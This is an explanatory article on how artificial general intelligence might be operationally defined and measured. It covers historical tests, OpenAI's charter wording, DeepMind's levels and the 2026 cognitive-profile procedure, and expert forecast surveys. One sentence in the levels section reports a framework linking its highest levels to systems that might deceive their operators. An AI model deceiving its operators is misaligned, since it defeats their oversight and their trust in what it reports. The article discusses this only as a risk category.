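# Operational definitions of artificial general intelligence and why they are hard to check

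## What is an operational definition of AGI, and what kinds are there?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI with broad abilities at or above a human level. In September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended a press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era" (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). Days later, Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived (Roytburg, *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, 2026). The AGI Society, a research association, pointed out in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither man had named a definition, a test or a threshold.

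An operational definition fixes in advance which observation or measurement would settle whether a term applies to something. A driving test works this way. Nobody can observe safe driving in general, so an examiner sits beside the candidate for a short drive and counts faults. This count is the measure. The licensing authority also sets a threshold, the number of faults above which the candidate fails. The threshold turns the count into a pass or a fail, but it would be arbitrary without some idea of how a comparison group performs, here roughly the competent drivers already on the road. A definition of AGI also needs a measure, a comparison group and a threshold, and most of the proposals below leave at least one of them open.

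There are reasonable arguments for accepting a loose definition of AGI. In *What is AGI?* (2013), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) answered the complaint that AGI is too ill-defined to discuss by arguing that people did useful work on numbers and self-driving cars before they had precise definitions of either. In *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (2012), Adams, Arel and colleagues thought human intelligence too varied for any comprehensive, fine-grained measure and settled for a broad practical goal. A loose definition is good enough to guide research, but it is much less useful when someone announces that a system has achieved AGI or signs a contract that depends on it.

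### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" is in Mark Gubrud's 1997 paper on arms races, *Nanotechnology and International Security*. It warned that self-replicating nanotechnology, or military production run entirely by advanced AI, would destabilise a confrontation between roughly equal powers. By AGI, Gubrud meant systems that rival or surpass the brain in complexity and speed, can reason with general knowledge, and are "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human intelligence. The wording still appears in *AGI*, a briefing by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Gubrud added that such systems need not be conscious, as long as they could replace human brains in this work.

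Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, coined the term again without knowing of Gubrud's paper. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which Legg co-authored, dates this to 2001. Ben Goertzel dates it to "2002 or so" in *Who coined the term "AGI"?*. Goertzel needed a title for a book that he and Cassio Pennachin had been calling "Real AI". The book appeared in 2007 as *Artificial General Intelligence* and described systems with some self-understanding and self-control that could handle complex problems in many contexts and "learn to solve new problems that they didn't know about" when they were created.

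An overview page at Temple University, also titled *Artificial General Intelligence*, traces the "general" in AGI to psychologists' notion of general intelligence, or *g*. Charles Spearman proposed *g* in 1904 as a single factor behind a person's overall intellectual performance.

Companies later adopted the term from researchers. OpenAI wrote a definition into its charter in 2018, and METR lists Google DeepMind, xAI and DeepSeek among the other developers that have said they intend to build AGI. METR also lists a definition based on $100 billion in profit, which press reports attributed to Microsoft and OpenAI.

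### Four early tests

Alan Turing proposed the imitation game in 1950. A judge converses in writing with a machine and a person, and the machine passes if the judge cannot tell which is which. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman described the game as an "operational definition" that let Turing avoid arguing over the vague word "intelligent". How hard the test is to pass depends heavily on its settings. The Loebner Prize, a yearly contest, reserved $100,000 for a program that could fool about half the judges over 30 minutes while also interpreting sound and pictures. MIRI reported in 2013 that no program had come close enough to win it. When Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran five-minute text conversations in 2025, judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. A pass shows that a machine can keep up a human-seeming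 conversation for as long as the judges question it, but not whether it can do anything else. Cohen (2005), in *If Not Turing's Test, Then What?*, records the critics' complaint that the test is too tied to language and is not grounded in the physical world.

Nils Nilsson, one of AI's early leaders, wanted to replace Turing's game with an "employment test". In a 2005 article, excerpted at length by the Foresight Institute, he wrote that AI programs "must be able to perform the jobs ordinarily performed by humans". The test would measure progress by the fraction of jobs that machines could do acceptably. Nilsson took the jobs from an American employment listing of more than 1,500 occupations, and the sample in his lecture slides *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science* (2008) runs from roofer's helper and dishwasher to paralegal and marriage counsellor. To colleagues who might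 call this far too difficult, he replied that humans do all of those jobs, and asked what else human-level AI could mean. He did concede that machines need only be capable of automating the jobs, since many of today's jobs will disappear anyway, as buggy-whip making did.

This test is the forerunner of today's work-based definitions. It comes with a measure, but leaves open what "acceptably" means and what fraction of jobs would be enough. MIRI, which preferred this test to its rivals, suggested a vocational exam for each job, modelled on the written and road tests for an American commercial driver's licence, but conceded that probably no single person could pass a long list of them. The measure also doesn't distinguish a general system from a collection of narrow ones. Fifteen hundred separate programs, one for each occupation, would score 100%, as would one system that could do every job.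 Nilsson recognised this and argued for building "general-purpose, educable systems" that could learn any of the jobs, a goal that Adams and colleagues adopted.

The coffee test comes from a 2007 prediction by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, recounted by MIRI, that no robot would ever make coffee in a house it had not seen before. In 2012 Goertzel and colleagues turned the prediction into a proposed test, in which the robot has to identify the coffee machine, work out the buttons and find the coffee in the cupboard. Success would show that a machine can see, handle objects and improvise in an unfamiliar room, none of which the judges in a Turing test can check. But it would be almost no evidence that the machine could draft a contract or plan a year's work, and a robot designed only for kitchens might pass. The Foresight Institute observes that the task fits within one entry on Nilsson's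 list, "maid and housekeeping cleaner".

In Goertzel's robot student test, a robot enrols at a human university, attends classes as people do, and earns a degree. This takes years, while the other tests take minutes or hours. Universities already provide the measure, the comparison group and the pass mark, which makes the test attractive. A degree would be good evidence of sustained learning across several subjects if the robot did that learning at the university. But a system that had absorbed the textbooks beforehand could graduate on stored knowledge, without learning anything in class. Passing courses also wouldn't show how well the robot would do in a job, where work doesn't come as set questions.

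### Three families of definition

Many more definitions followed. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) examined nine prominent ones in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* before adding their own. The AGI Society says there is still no generally accepted empirical test. But most current definitions belong to one of three families, based on what someone would have to measure.

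Some definitions of AGI are based on paid work. The best known, in OpenAI's charter, describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The case for this approach is that work is where AGI would matter most to most people, and that employers and customers already judge, with their own money, whether a job has been done well. Definitions based on profit or economic growth are borderline cases because they measure the work's effects. For instance, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has tied AGI to growth of 10% a year.

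Other definitions compare a system with human mental abilities. Roytburg quotes a widely cited version, in which an AGI can match or surpass the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". A machine may be capable of a job for years before anyone gives it one, because firms take time to reorganise and laws may reserve a task for people. A definition based on abilities avoids this delay, and it can draw on a century of research on how to test minds.

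The remaining family defines AGI by the capacity to learn. ARC Prize runs benchmarks built on unfamiliar puzzles and games. The AGI Society summarises its aim as measuring progress toward systems capable of "acquiring new skills efficiently". The argument is that developers can prepare a system for any fixed list of tasks, so its performance on the list may reflect that preparation. People want a general intelligence to cope with tasks that are not on the list. The idea is at least as old as Turing, who suggested building a "child machine" and teaching it.

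A system can meet one of these kinds of definition and fail another. One trained on most of the world's written knowledge might do a great deal of paid work but be slow to learn new skills. A system that learns very quickly might know too little to do work worth paying for. And a system could match educated adults on every mental test but still need constant human supervision, so it would not be "highly autonomous", as the charter requires.

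### From a test score to a claim about AGI

Whichever family a definition belongs to, someone has to infer a broad quality from a limited set of results. Psychologists use the term construct validity for the degree to which a test measures the quality it is meant to measure. In AI, chess is the standard example of how this inference can go wrong. Allen Newell and colleagues wrote in 1958 that a successful chess machine would seem to have reached "the core of human intellectual endeavor", though they added that there might be some trick as different from human thought as a wheel is from a leg, and just as effective. IBM's Deep Blue later beat the world champion, but Adams and colleagues note that it could not apply that skill to any other kind of problem unless people substantially reprogrammed it. The result was a valid measure of chess skill, but people had been wrong to expect chess skill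 to indicate broader intelligence.

This mistake is especially easy to make with tests designed for humans. Ernest Davis, writing for the OECD, explains that such tests are meant to tell people apart or judge whether someone is fit for a task, so their designers assume that everyone who takes them has the basic features of human intelligence. For example, a driving examiner can assume that a human candidate knows a child may follow a ball into the road, but would have to check whether a machine knows this.

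Preparing for the specific tasks in a test can also make the result a poor measure of general ability. Google mapped almost every road in fine detail before its early driverless cars drove on them, so their driving was weaker evidence of general competence than it first seemed. MIRI called this a series of "cheats" that an AI scientist of the 1960s might not have foreseen. For AI models, the risk is that the training data included the test questions or their solutions. The usual remedy is a held-out test, whose questions the examiners keep private. Burnell and colleagues want held-out questions for every mental ability they would measure, and they consider existing benchmarks insufficient, partly because many of the good ones are fully public. They also want an independent party to audit the tasks and results, since outsiders cannot inspect private questions.

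An operational definition also has to specify whether it applies to a model or a system. A model is the trained network itself. A system, which is what people use, is the model together with a harness, the software that supplies tools, memory and instructions. Changing the harness can change a model's score greatly. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark in which the player has to work out the aim of an unfamiliar environment without written instructions. The AGI Society reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on it with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserved the model's reasoning between requests. If a definition set its threshold at 90%, the model would meet it only with the second harness.

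Burnell and colleagues favour testing the whole system because that is what people will rely on, and because developers often do not disclose the parts. They admit the awkward consequence that a model becomes more intelligent when someone improves its harness, as if a person became more intelligent when handed a calculator. Tools can also change what a test measures. For example, a test of memory for historical events becomes a test of internet search once the system can go online. At a minimum, they require that the people in the comparison group get the same tools.

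AI systems also show jaggedness, a very uneven spread of ability that puts them far above people on some tasks and far below on others. OpenAI reports that Astra scores 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary computer software. The two percentages have no common unit, so by themselves they are little evidence of unevenness. Burnell and colleagues would instead give the same tasks to the system and to a broad sample of adults with at least a secondary education, then record what share of those people the system beats on each of ten mental faculties. They call the result a cognitive profile.

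People's abilities are uneven too. MIRI remarks that most people are mediocre or worse at most tasks and far above average at only a few. Still, people's scores on different mental tests tend to rise and fall together, the pattern that led Spearman to *g*. This lets an examiner infer a lot from a few results. We can't assume that the same inference holds for a machine, so a strict rule is attractive. Burnell and colleagues come close to one when they write that a system lagging behind humans in even one of the ten faculties cannot match the generality of human intelligence. But if "behind humans" means below the median of the comparison sample, at least half of the people in that sample would fail too, since half of them are below the median on any one faculty.

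## What does "outperform humans at most economically valuable work" mean?

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically ..." in the sentence that states the company's mission, to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. OpenAI attached no test or threshold to the definition and didn't explain any of the words. Yet it promised that if a safety-conscious rival came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with the rival and start helping. It left the specifics to case-by-case agreements, but suggested that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". Nobody can estimate that chance without some idea of what would count as success.

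Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, found the wording unchanged since at least March 2019. During that time, OpenAI's contract with Microsoft also came to depend on AGI. But OpenAI has used other wordings. *Our vision for the future of AGI* refers to "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which describes intelligence rather than work. In April 2026, OpenAI's chief executive restated the company's principles in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), keeping the mission but giving no definition of AGI.

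### The case for defining AGI by work

The Charter definition does not depend on how a system works inside. A neural network, a hand-written program or something nobody has thought of yet would qualify if it did the work, so deciding whether a machine is AGI does not require settling whether it understands anything.

The definition also tracks something that matters to society. Todd argues in *Do we already have AGI?* that an AI with a narrower range than people remains a tool that makes workers more productive, while an AI that could do almost everything people do would be more like an expansion of the labour force. Because research is also work, such an AI could speed up its own development. If Todd is right, the human level is a natural threshold and work is a natural thing to measure.

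The word "most" is also useful because AI abilities are so uneven. Under the Charter definition, a machine that could do four-fifths of the world's jobs would count as AGI, even though a rule that fails a system for one weak faculty could exclude it.

These are good reasons to use the phrase in a mission statement, but an operational definition should also lead two careful people with the same evidence to the same verdict. In early 2026, the policy analyst Dean Ball claimed that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at least met OpenAI's definition. Ajeya Cotra, who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, disagreed because people did useful cognitive things that the model could not, such as running a vending machine at a profit. But a few failures or successes can't settle a claim about most work. Cotra remarked that people easily read phrases like "virtually all" in very different ways.

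### "Highly autonomous"

OpenAI did not specify how long a system must work without help to count as autonomous. METR's narrower definition of AGI includes "complex, months-long projects". Much of the evidence comes from shorter work. For instance, *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026) tested language models on realistic workplace tasks, most of which take a person between one and ten hours. A system could do every hour-long piece of an audit well and still be unable to run the audit, which also requires dividing up the work, noticing in the third week that a figure from the first week was wrong, and going back to fix it.

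A length of time also means little without a success rate. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a software task can be, in hours of expert human work, for the model to complete it with a given reliability. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached about three hours at 80% reliability in May 2026. If a job consisted of ten three-hour tasks in a row, with an 80% success rate on each and no way to fix a mistake, the model would finish the whole job about 11% of the time.

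OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* describes a future in which "deciding what is worth doing" remains a key role for people. A system could still be highly autonomous in that future, since most employees don't choose their employer's goals either. But instructions can leave the worker almost none of the thinking, as in "rename this column," or nearly all of it, as in "find out why sales fell in Ohio." A definition would have to specify how detailed the instructions can be.

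The amount of human checking a system may need is perhaps the hardest part of the definition to pin down. In *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대*, an article on a paper by 22 AI researchers, the Korean journalist Jeong Seung-pil (2026) reported that AI wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic's developers approved in May 2026. But the share of the company's research and development tasks that AI completed with people only supervising was 26% in August, up from 1% in March. The two figures measure different things in different months, so they can't be compared exactly, but the first is a poor measure of autonomy. Requiring no supervision at all would be too strict, because firms also review the work of junior lawyers and new programmers. A fairer rule might be that the system needs no more checking than a competent person in the same job.

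### "Outperform"

Suppose an AI drafts 100 contracts. In 95 of them, its draft is worth $100 more to the client than the one a lawyer would have written. In the other five, it misses a clause, which costs the client $5,000. The AI wins 95% of the comparisons, but the clients end up $15,500 worse off in total than if lawyers had drafted the contracts. So a system can outperform people in most comparisons and still do worse on average. The average is the better measure here, but only if the test is large enough to include the failures. A random sample of ten of these contracts would include none of the bad ones about 60% of the time.

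Some employers would not accept better average performance as enough. A hospital might reject a system that made fewer mistakes than its doctors if those mistakes were ones no doctor would make and no colleague would think to look for. On this reading, a system outperforms people only if its failures are also no worse than theirs.

Definitions also differ on how much the AI may cost. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) asked researchers when machines would do tasks "better and more cheaply" than human workers. The Forecasting Research Institute allows the AI to cost up to five times as much as the equivalent human labour. A system that did better work at three times the price would meet the second standard and fail the first. A system that did slightly worse work at a hundredth of the price would fail both, although many employers would want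 it. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* can count that system's work as a success, because it requires only that the evaluator's rating reach a fixed pass mark. However, its results therefore don't show whether the AI outperformed humans.

One way to combine quality, price, speed and the risk of disaster is to ask whether an employer would choose an AI or a human, since an employer has to weigh them all together. Todd reads the Charter definition as meaning that, for almost any job, you would prefer to hire an AI over a human. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) applies a similar idea to programming. Its milestone is an AI so useful for coding that the leading AI company, if it had to choose, would give up its human programmers before it gave up AI. But an employer's choice also depends on liability law, insurance and what customers will accept, none of which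 are properties of the AI. The programming milestone also compares AI without engineers to engineers without AI, so a company could reach it and still keep every engineer because people and AI together did better than either alone.

### "Humans"

Outperforming the median person would be easy in most skilled jobs, because the median person can't do them. An AI that performed surgery slightly better than a randomly chosen adult would be dangerous. Todd likewise says that a comparison with random people is not very interesting, because employers look for people who specialise in the job.

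A definition also has to specify which of the people who do a job the AI must outperform. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a survey of machine-learning researchers, used the median human paid to do the task. The Forecasting Research Institute uses the professional at the 90th percentile, and METR asks for "expert level". In a profession of 100 people, an AI that was better than 60 of them would meet the median standard but fall well short of the 90th percentile. If the standard were the best person in each job, one brilliant tax lawyer could prevent AI from meeting it in tax law for years. A median standard has the opposite drawback, since an AI could meet it while half the profession was still better.

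The date of the comparison also matters, because people now use AI in their work. If the people being compared may use the latest tools, each improvement in AI also raises the human performance it has to beat. *Forecasting AI Progress* avoided this problem by comparing machines with people paid to do the task in 2019. The Forecasting Research Institute fixed human performance at its 2025 level.

### "Systems"

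OpenAI wrote the plural "systems", which could mean either that there may be more than one AGI, each able to do most work, or that many systems together do most work. Under the second meaning, a large enough collection of specialized systems would qualify. *Forecasting AI Progress* used the second meaning when it asked when machines would "collectively" be able to perform more than 90% of economically relevant tasks.

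The collective reading is reasonable for predicting unemployment, because a clerk who loses a job to a narrow program is no better off than one who loses it to a general one. But it drops the requirement of generality, as does Nilsson's employment test, on which 1,500 separate programs could earn full marks. It is also less useful for predicting which future jobs could be automated. A general system might take on an occupation that appears next year, while a set of specialized programs would need someone to build another one.

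Current products fall in between. A developer can put the same model into a coding harness, a customer-service harness and a legal one, and it isn't obvious whether that makes one system or three. The Forecasting Research Institute asks for a single, commercially available AI system, so a model that a company used only internally would not count, however capable.

### "Economically valuable work"

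The charter doesn't limit work to desk jobs. Read literally, it includes roofing, nursing and picking fruit, so AGI would require either capable robots or near-total dominance of non-physical work. Many later definitions drop this requirement. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute both consider only non-physical work, and OpenAI's own test of paid work, GDPval, draws on mostly digital occupations. There is a reasonable case for the restriction, since an AI that could do all desk work would be enormously important even without robots. But it changes the definition substantially, because manual workers are a big part of the labour force.

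It is also unclear whether "economically valuable" work includes unpaid work. If the phrase means "paid", looking after a child at home counts when a nanny does it but not when a parent does. If unpaid work counts, somebody has to decide what it is worth, for example by valuing the parent's time at a nanny's wage.

Some jobs are reserved for people by law or custom. Grace and colleagues told participants to ignore any aspect of a task where being human is itself an advantage, such as being accepted on a jury. They also told them to "think feasibility, not adoption", meaning that they should consider what AI can do rather than what people use it for. Both instructions are sensible, but applying them to a real job takes some judgement. A machine might write a better ruling than a judge, but part of what the public wants from a judge may be that a person answers for the decision.

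### "Most"

Suppose all the other words had agreed meanings. "Most" would still need a unit to count. Take an economy with 100 workers:

- 10 programmers, who earn $150,000 each
- 20 clerks, who earn $50,000 each
- 10 managers, who earn $200,000 each
- 60 manual workers, who earn $40,000 each

AI outperforms the programmers, clerks and managers, but not the manual workers. The first three groups earn $4.5 million of the $6.9 million total wage bill.

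| What is counted | AI outperforms | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupations | 3 | 4 | 75% |
| Wages | $4.5 million | $6.9 million | 65% |
| Workers | 40 | 100 | 40% |
| Workers at desks | 40 | 40 | 100% |

If "most" means more than half, this AI is AGI when measured by occupations, wages or desk work, but not when measured by workers. If it means at least 90%, as in *Forecasting AI Progress*, the AI is AGI only when measured by desk work.

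Wages are probably the closest of these measures to "economically valuable", since they are roughly what employers will pay for the work. But they give a manager five times the weight of a manual worker, and someone worried about mass unemployment would rather count workers. Counting occupations is the weakest measure, because the result depends on how finely a statistician divides the list. Splitting the manual workers into six occupations of ten people each lowers the share from 75% to 33%, although neither the AI nor the work has changed.

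Counting tasks instead of occupations can also change the result. If an AI outperformed people at 90% of the tasks in each of the four jobs, but every job had an essential task it couldn't do, it would outperform people at most tasks but in none of the occupations. The Forecasting Research Institute uses both units. Its definition requires the AI to do better on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every primarily non-physical occupation. This is precise, but much stricter than "most", since an AI that fell short in a single occupation would not qualify as AGI.

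### A threshold that uncrosses itself

Another problem with the wage measure is that once AI succeeds at some kinds of work, their price can fall, which shrinks their share of the total. Suppose competition among AI suppliers cuts the price of programming, clerical work and management to a fifth of what it was, so that work that used to cost $4.5 million now costs $0.9 million. Manual work still costs $2.4 million, so the automated share of the total falls from 65% to 27%.

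The AI is as capable as before, and people are getting the same work from it. But as AI makes work cheaper, that work makes up a smaller share of spending, and here the AI's share of paid value has dropped from 65% to 27%. Anyone who measured "most" by current spending would have to conclude that AGI had arrived and then gone away.

This calculation assumes that people buy the same amount of the work after it gets cheaper, which they might not. If they bought five times as much, spending would return to $4.5 million and the share to 65%. To keep the share above half, they would have to buy about 2.7 times as much as before. Whether the threshold is still met therefore depends on how much cheap software and paperwork people buy, even though the definition is supposed to be about machine ability. Rising wages for manual workers would push the share down further.

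The obvious solution is to fix the list of work and its prices at a base year, much as economists track inflation with a fixed basket of goods. In the example, the AI would still score 65% on the base-year list however cheap its work became. Some survey questions already fix the list in effect. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, asked people how much of their own current work AI would be able to do by 2030. Over half of Anthropic's staff expected at least 80%, compared with 5% of US workers. Anthropic's staff are more optimistic about AI in general, but some of the difference may be because the two groups do different jobs.

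A fixed list leaves out the work that people move into. Suppose the 40 displaced workers found a new kind of job that AI could not do, at $60,000 each. They would earn $2.4 million, and the automated share of current spending would fall to 16%. The base-year measure would stay at 65% because it would not count the valuable new work that people did better than machines. Over long periods this becomes absurd. With a base year of 1800, when most people worked on the land, tractors and combine harvesters might do most of the work on the list. But a very recent base year brings back the moving denominator, as statisticians keep removing whatever AI has made cheap. A reasonable compromise is to report both AI's share of a fixed list, to show whether AI has improved, and its share of current work, to show how much is left for people.

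Cotra would rather avoid measuring shares of work. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra proposed as a milestone a "completely self-sufficient AI population", meaning AI systems, together with chips, power plants and robots, that could keep making copies of themselves if every human suddenly died. This avoids disputes over what counts as the total amount of work, because the necessary work is whatever survival requires. But it is far more demanding than the Charter definition, and it depends on how many robots people have built and put to work. No one could check it directly either, and Cotra expects a period in which it will be unclear how replaceable the last few human workers are.

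### How the wording moved a forecast by decades

The choice between tasks and occupations moved a forecast by almost 70 years in a survey from autumn 2023. Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, asking some about "high-level machine intelligence" and others about "full automation of labor". The first is reached when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and the second when machines could do the same for every occupation. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of the first by 2047 (1,714 answers) and of the second by 2116 (774 answers).

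It is difficult to see how both forecasts could be right. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation, or very nearly. Nor was this a fluke of one survey. The forum post *High level machine intelligence and full automation of labor* compares the results from three rounds, with these years for a 50% chance:

| Survey | All tasks | All occupations | Gap |
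|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The gap also appears in the raw answers. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) looked at the participants who were asked how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance. Their median answer was 20 years for tasks and 70 years for occupations.

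Nobody knows why participants gave later dates for occupations than for tasks, but in the journal version of the paper, published in October 2025, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues point to two differences between the questions. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations came after several others, which asked participants to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about the hardest case just beforehand may have led them to give later dates.

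The 2024 preprint suggested two more explanations. Participants might have pictured physical work when they thought about occupations but not when they thought about tasks, or they might have assumed that full automation meant adoption, despite the instruction to ignore it. The first doesn't fit well with the jobs participants named as the last to be automated, since the largest category was computer and mathematical work. The second has some support, because *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, misreads the occupations forecast as requiring economic deployment. Participants in a hurry could probably make the same mistake as specialists who had the paper in front of them.

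Answers to the tasks version also depended on how the question was asked. Participants who chose a year for a given probability put a 50% chance at 17 years away, while those who chose a probability for a given year put it at 34. Grace and colleagues gave the two groups equal weight, so the 2047 date combines both. Adamczewski also combined tasks with occupations, used medians, and got 2073. He found that people had reported the earlier tasks forecast far more widely than the occupations one.

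All of these dates are now outdated. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with progress over the 18 months to October 2026 and found that AI experts had expected slower progress than took place. Grace's organisation, AI Impacts, repeated its survey in 2024, but in 2025 it still described the results as "coming soon".

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the newest comparable survey in April and May 2026. It asked experts how likely it was that most members of its panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI existed by the institute's definition. The median expert gave this an 80% chance. If it happened, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 75% chance by 2065. Together, these answers put the overall chance at 50% sometime between 2050 and 2065. *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, from the AI Futures Project,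 describes an earlier forecasting exercise whose participants had a median of 2030 for AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task. That standard sounds at least as demanding, but the date is decades earlier. Unlike the two halves of the 2023 survey, these were different groups of people, so the wording can't explain the whole gap.

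## How do definitions based on levels of human performance work?

Another way to define AGI is by how an AI ranks against a group of people on the same tests. A system at the 90th percentile did better than 90% of the group. Unlike a share of wages, this rank doesn't change when the price of programming falls. It also provides a common unit for very different tests, such as Astra's in mathematics and computer use, whose raw scores don't share one.

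Google DeepMind has published two frameworks of this kind. The 2023 framework sorts AI systems into levels, and the 2026 one describes how to test them.

### The 2023 levels

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* rates systems on performance (how well they do a task compared with people) and generality (the range of tasks they do that well). It has six levels of performance and two of generality, narrow and general. A general system must handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including metacognitive ones such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help. The examples below show where Morris and colleagues placed systems in 2023.

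| Level | Minimum performance | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the tasks |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or slightly better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, an early rule-based program | ChatGPT |
| 2: Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None yet |
| 3: Expert | 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly | None yet |
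| 4: Virtuoso | 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None yet |

"Skilled adults" means adults who have the skill in question. An AI's English writing, for example, is compared only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. A system's overall level is the one it reaches on most tasks, so a Competent AGI could be superhuman at a few things. In September 2023, the best language models were Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics, so "Levels of AGI" rated them Emerging AGI overall. The mathematics rating, at least, is long out of date.

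Morris and colleagues preferred levels to a single threshold partly because standard levels of automation have made it easier to discuss progress and policy for self-driving cars. Rival definitions can also fit at different levels of the same scale. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that language models were already AGI, which corresponds to Emerging AGI on this scale. Morris and colleagues matched the definition in OpenAI's charter with Virtuoso AGI, though that depends on how one reads "outperform humans". If it means doing better than the median professional, the charter's threshold is closer to Competent AGI, two levels lower.

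"Levels of AGI" also links different risks to different levels. It associates Expert AGI with job losses across many industries, and Virtuoso AGI and superintelligence with systems that might deceive their operators. A government that watched only for a single AGI threshold might overlook problems that arise before it. But using levels still requires a way to tell whether a system has reached each one, including Competent AGI.

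Autonomy has a separate scale, because more capable systems make more autonomy possible but people may not want it. For instance, a learner taking a driving test has to drive, however good the car is at driving itself. At level 0, people do everything. At level 1 the AI is a tool, like a grammar checker, and at level 2 it is a consultant that does substantial tasks when asked, such as summarising a set of documents. At level 3 it collaborates with a person as an equal. At level 4 the AI leads while people give guidance or do parts of the job, and at level 5 it is a fully autonomous agent. Morris and colleagues expected level 5 to become practical only with Virtuoso AGI or superintelligence. The Charter definition, by contrast, makes autonomy part of what AGI is, so a system that isn't "highly autonomous" doesn't qualify, whatever else it can do.

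### Which tasks, and how many?

The thresholds for performance are fairly exact, but the ones for generality are not. Morris and colleagues left open which tasks a benchmark should include, what share of them a system must pass, and whether some tasks, such as learning new skills, should be required. They thought that people from many organisations and disciplines should help decide, and that testers would have to keep adding tasks because no list could be complete. They expected the required share to be very high but probably not 100%, since people are generally intelligent without being consistent across all tasks.

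Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks and a system does at least as well as the median skilled adult on 85 of them. "Levels of AGI" requires this performance on "most" tasks, so the system is Competent AGI. The paper also mentions a possible pass mark of 90%, under which the system would still be Emerging AGI. It adds that to show a system is not an AGI at some level, one only has to find tasks that people can typically do and the system can't. By this rule, if the 15 failures include reading a bus timetable, the system isn't Competent AGI, no matter how many other tasks it passes.

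Generality also comes in degrees. A system that could do all legal, accounting and programming work, but nothing else, would be much broader than a chess program, yet the 2023 levels have no category between narrow and general. The survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes this as the main complaint of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), who proposed five levels of generality in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*. Five levels would describe such a system better, but each level would need its own rule about which tasks to count.

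### The 2026 testing procedure

Burnell and colleagues replaced the open-ended list of tasks with ten mental faculties, taken from psychology and neuroscience. Eight are basic:

- perception
- generation, which means producing speech, text or actions
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition
- executive functions, such as planning and suppressing a habitual response

The other two faculties, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of the basic ones. Each faculty divides into abilities specific enough to test. Metacognition, for example, includes confidence calibration, which means that about 80% of the answers a system gives with 80% confidence should be right.

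The procedure has three stages. First, testers give the system many held-out tasks for each faculty. Each task should isolate one ability. If a system gets a word problem in a photograph wrong, it may have misread the photograph, forgotten a number or made a mistake in the arithmetic, and testing each ability separately would show which. The tasks should also vary in format, because a quirk of one format can raise or lower scores, and some should be easy for people, because AI systems sometimes fail at those.

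Second, the sample of adults does the same tasks under the same conditions, including the same instructions, worked examples and answer format. Third, the testers combine the results into one score per faculty and find the system's percentile on each. The simplest method is to add up the task results, and a more sophisticated one is item response theory, a statistical method that estimates ability while allowing for how hard each question is.

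The result is the system's cognitive profile, and Burnell and colleagues describe three that a system might have:

1. **Below the median on at least one faculty.** The system has significant weaknesses and will probably struggle in some real situations.
2. **Above the median on all ten.** It matches at least half of the sample on every faculty and will probably do well in many situations.
3. **At the 99th percentile on all ten.** It matches almost anyone in the sample, though the authors would want further scrutiny, because no practical sample captures everything people can do.

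They don't say which of these would be AGI. Few people would fit the second profile, though it may sound like a description of an average person. If the ten faculties were unrelated, about one person in 1,000 would be above the median on all of them. People's abilities tend to be correlated, so the true figure is higher. If scores followed a bell curve and every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5, about one person in 11 would qualify. On the same assumptions, about one in 100,000 would have the third profile.

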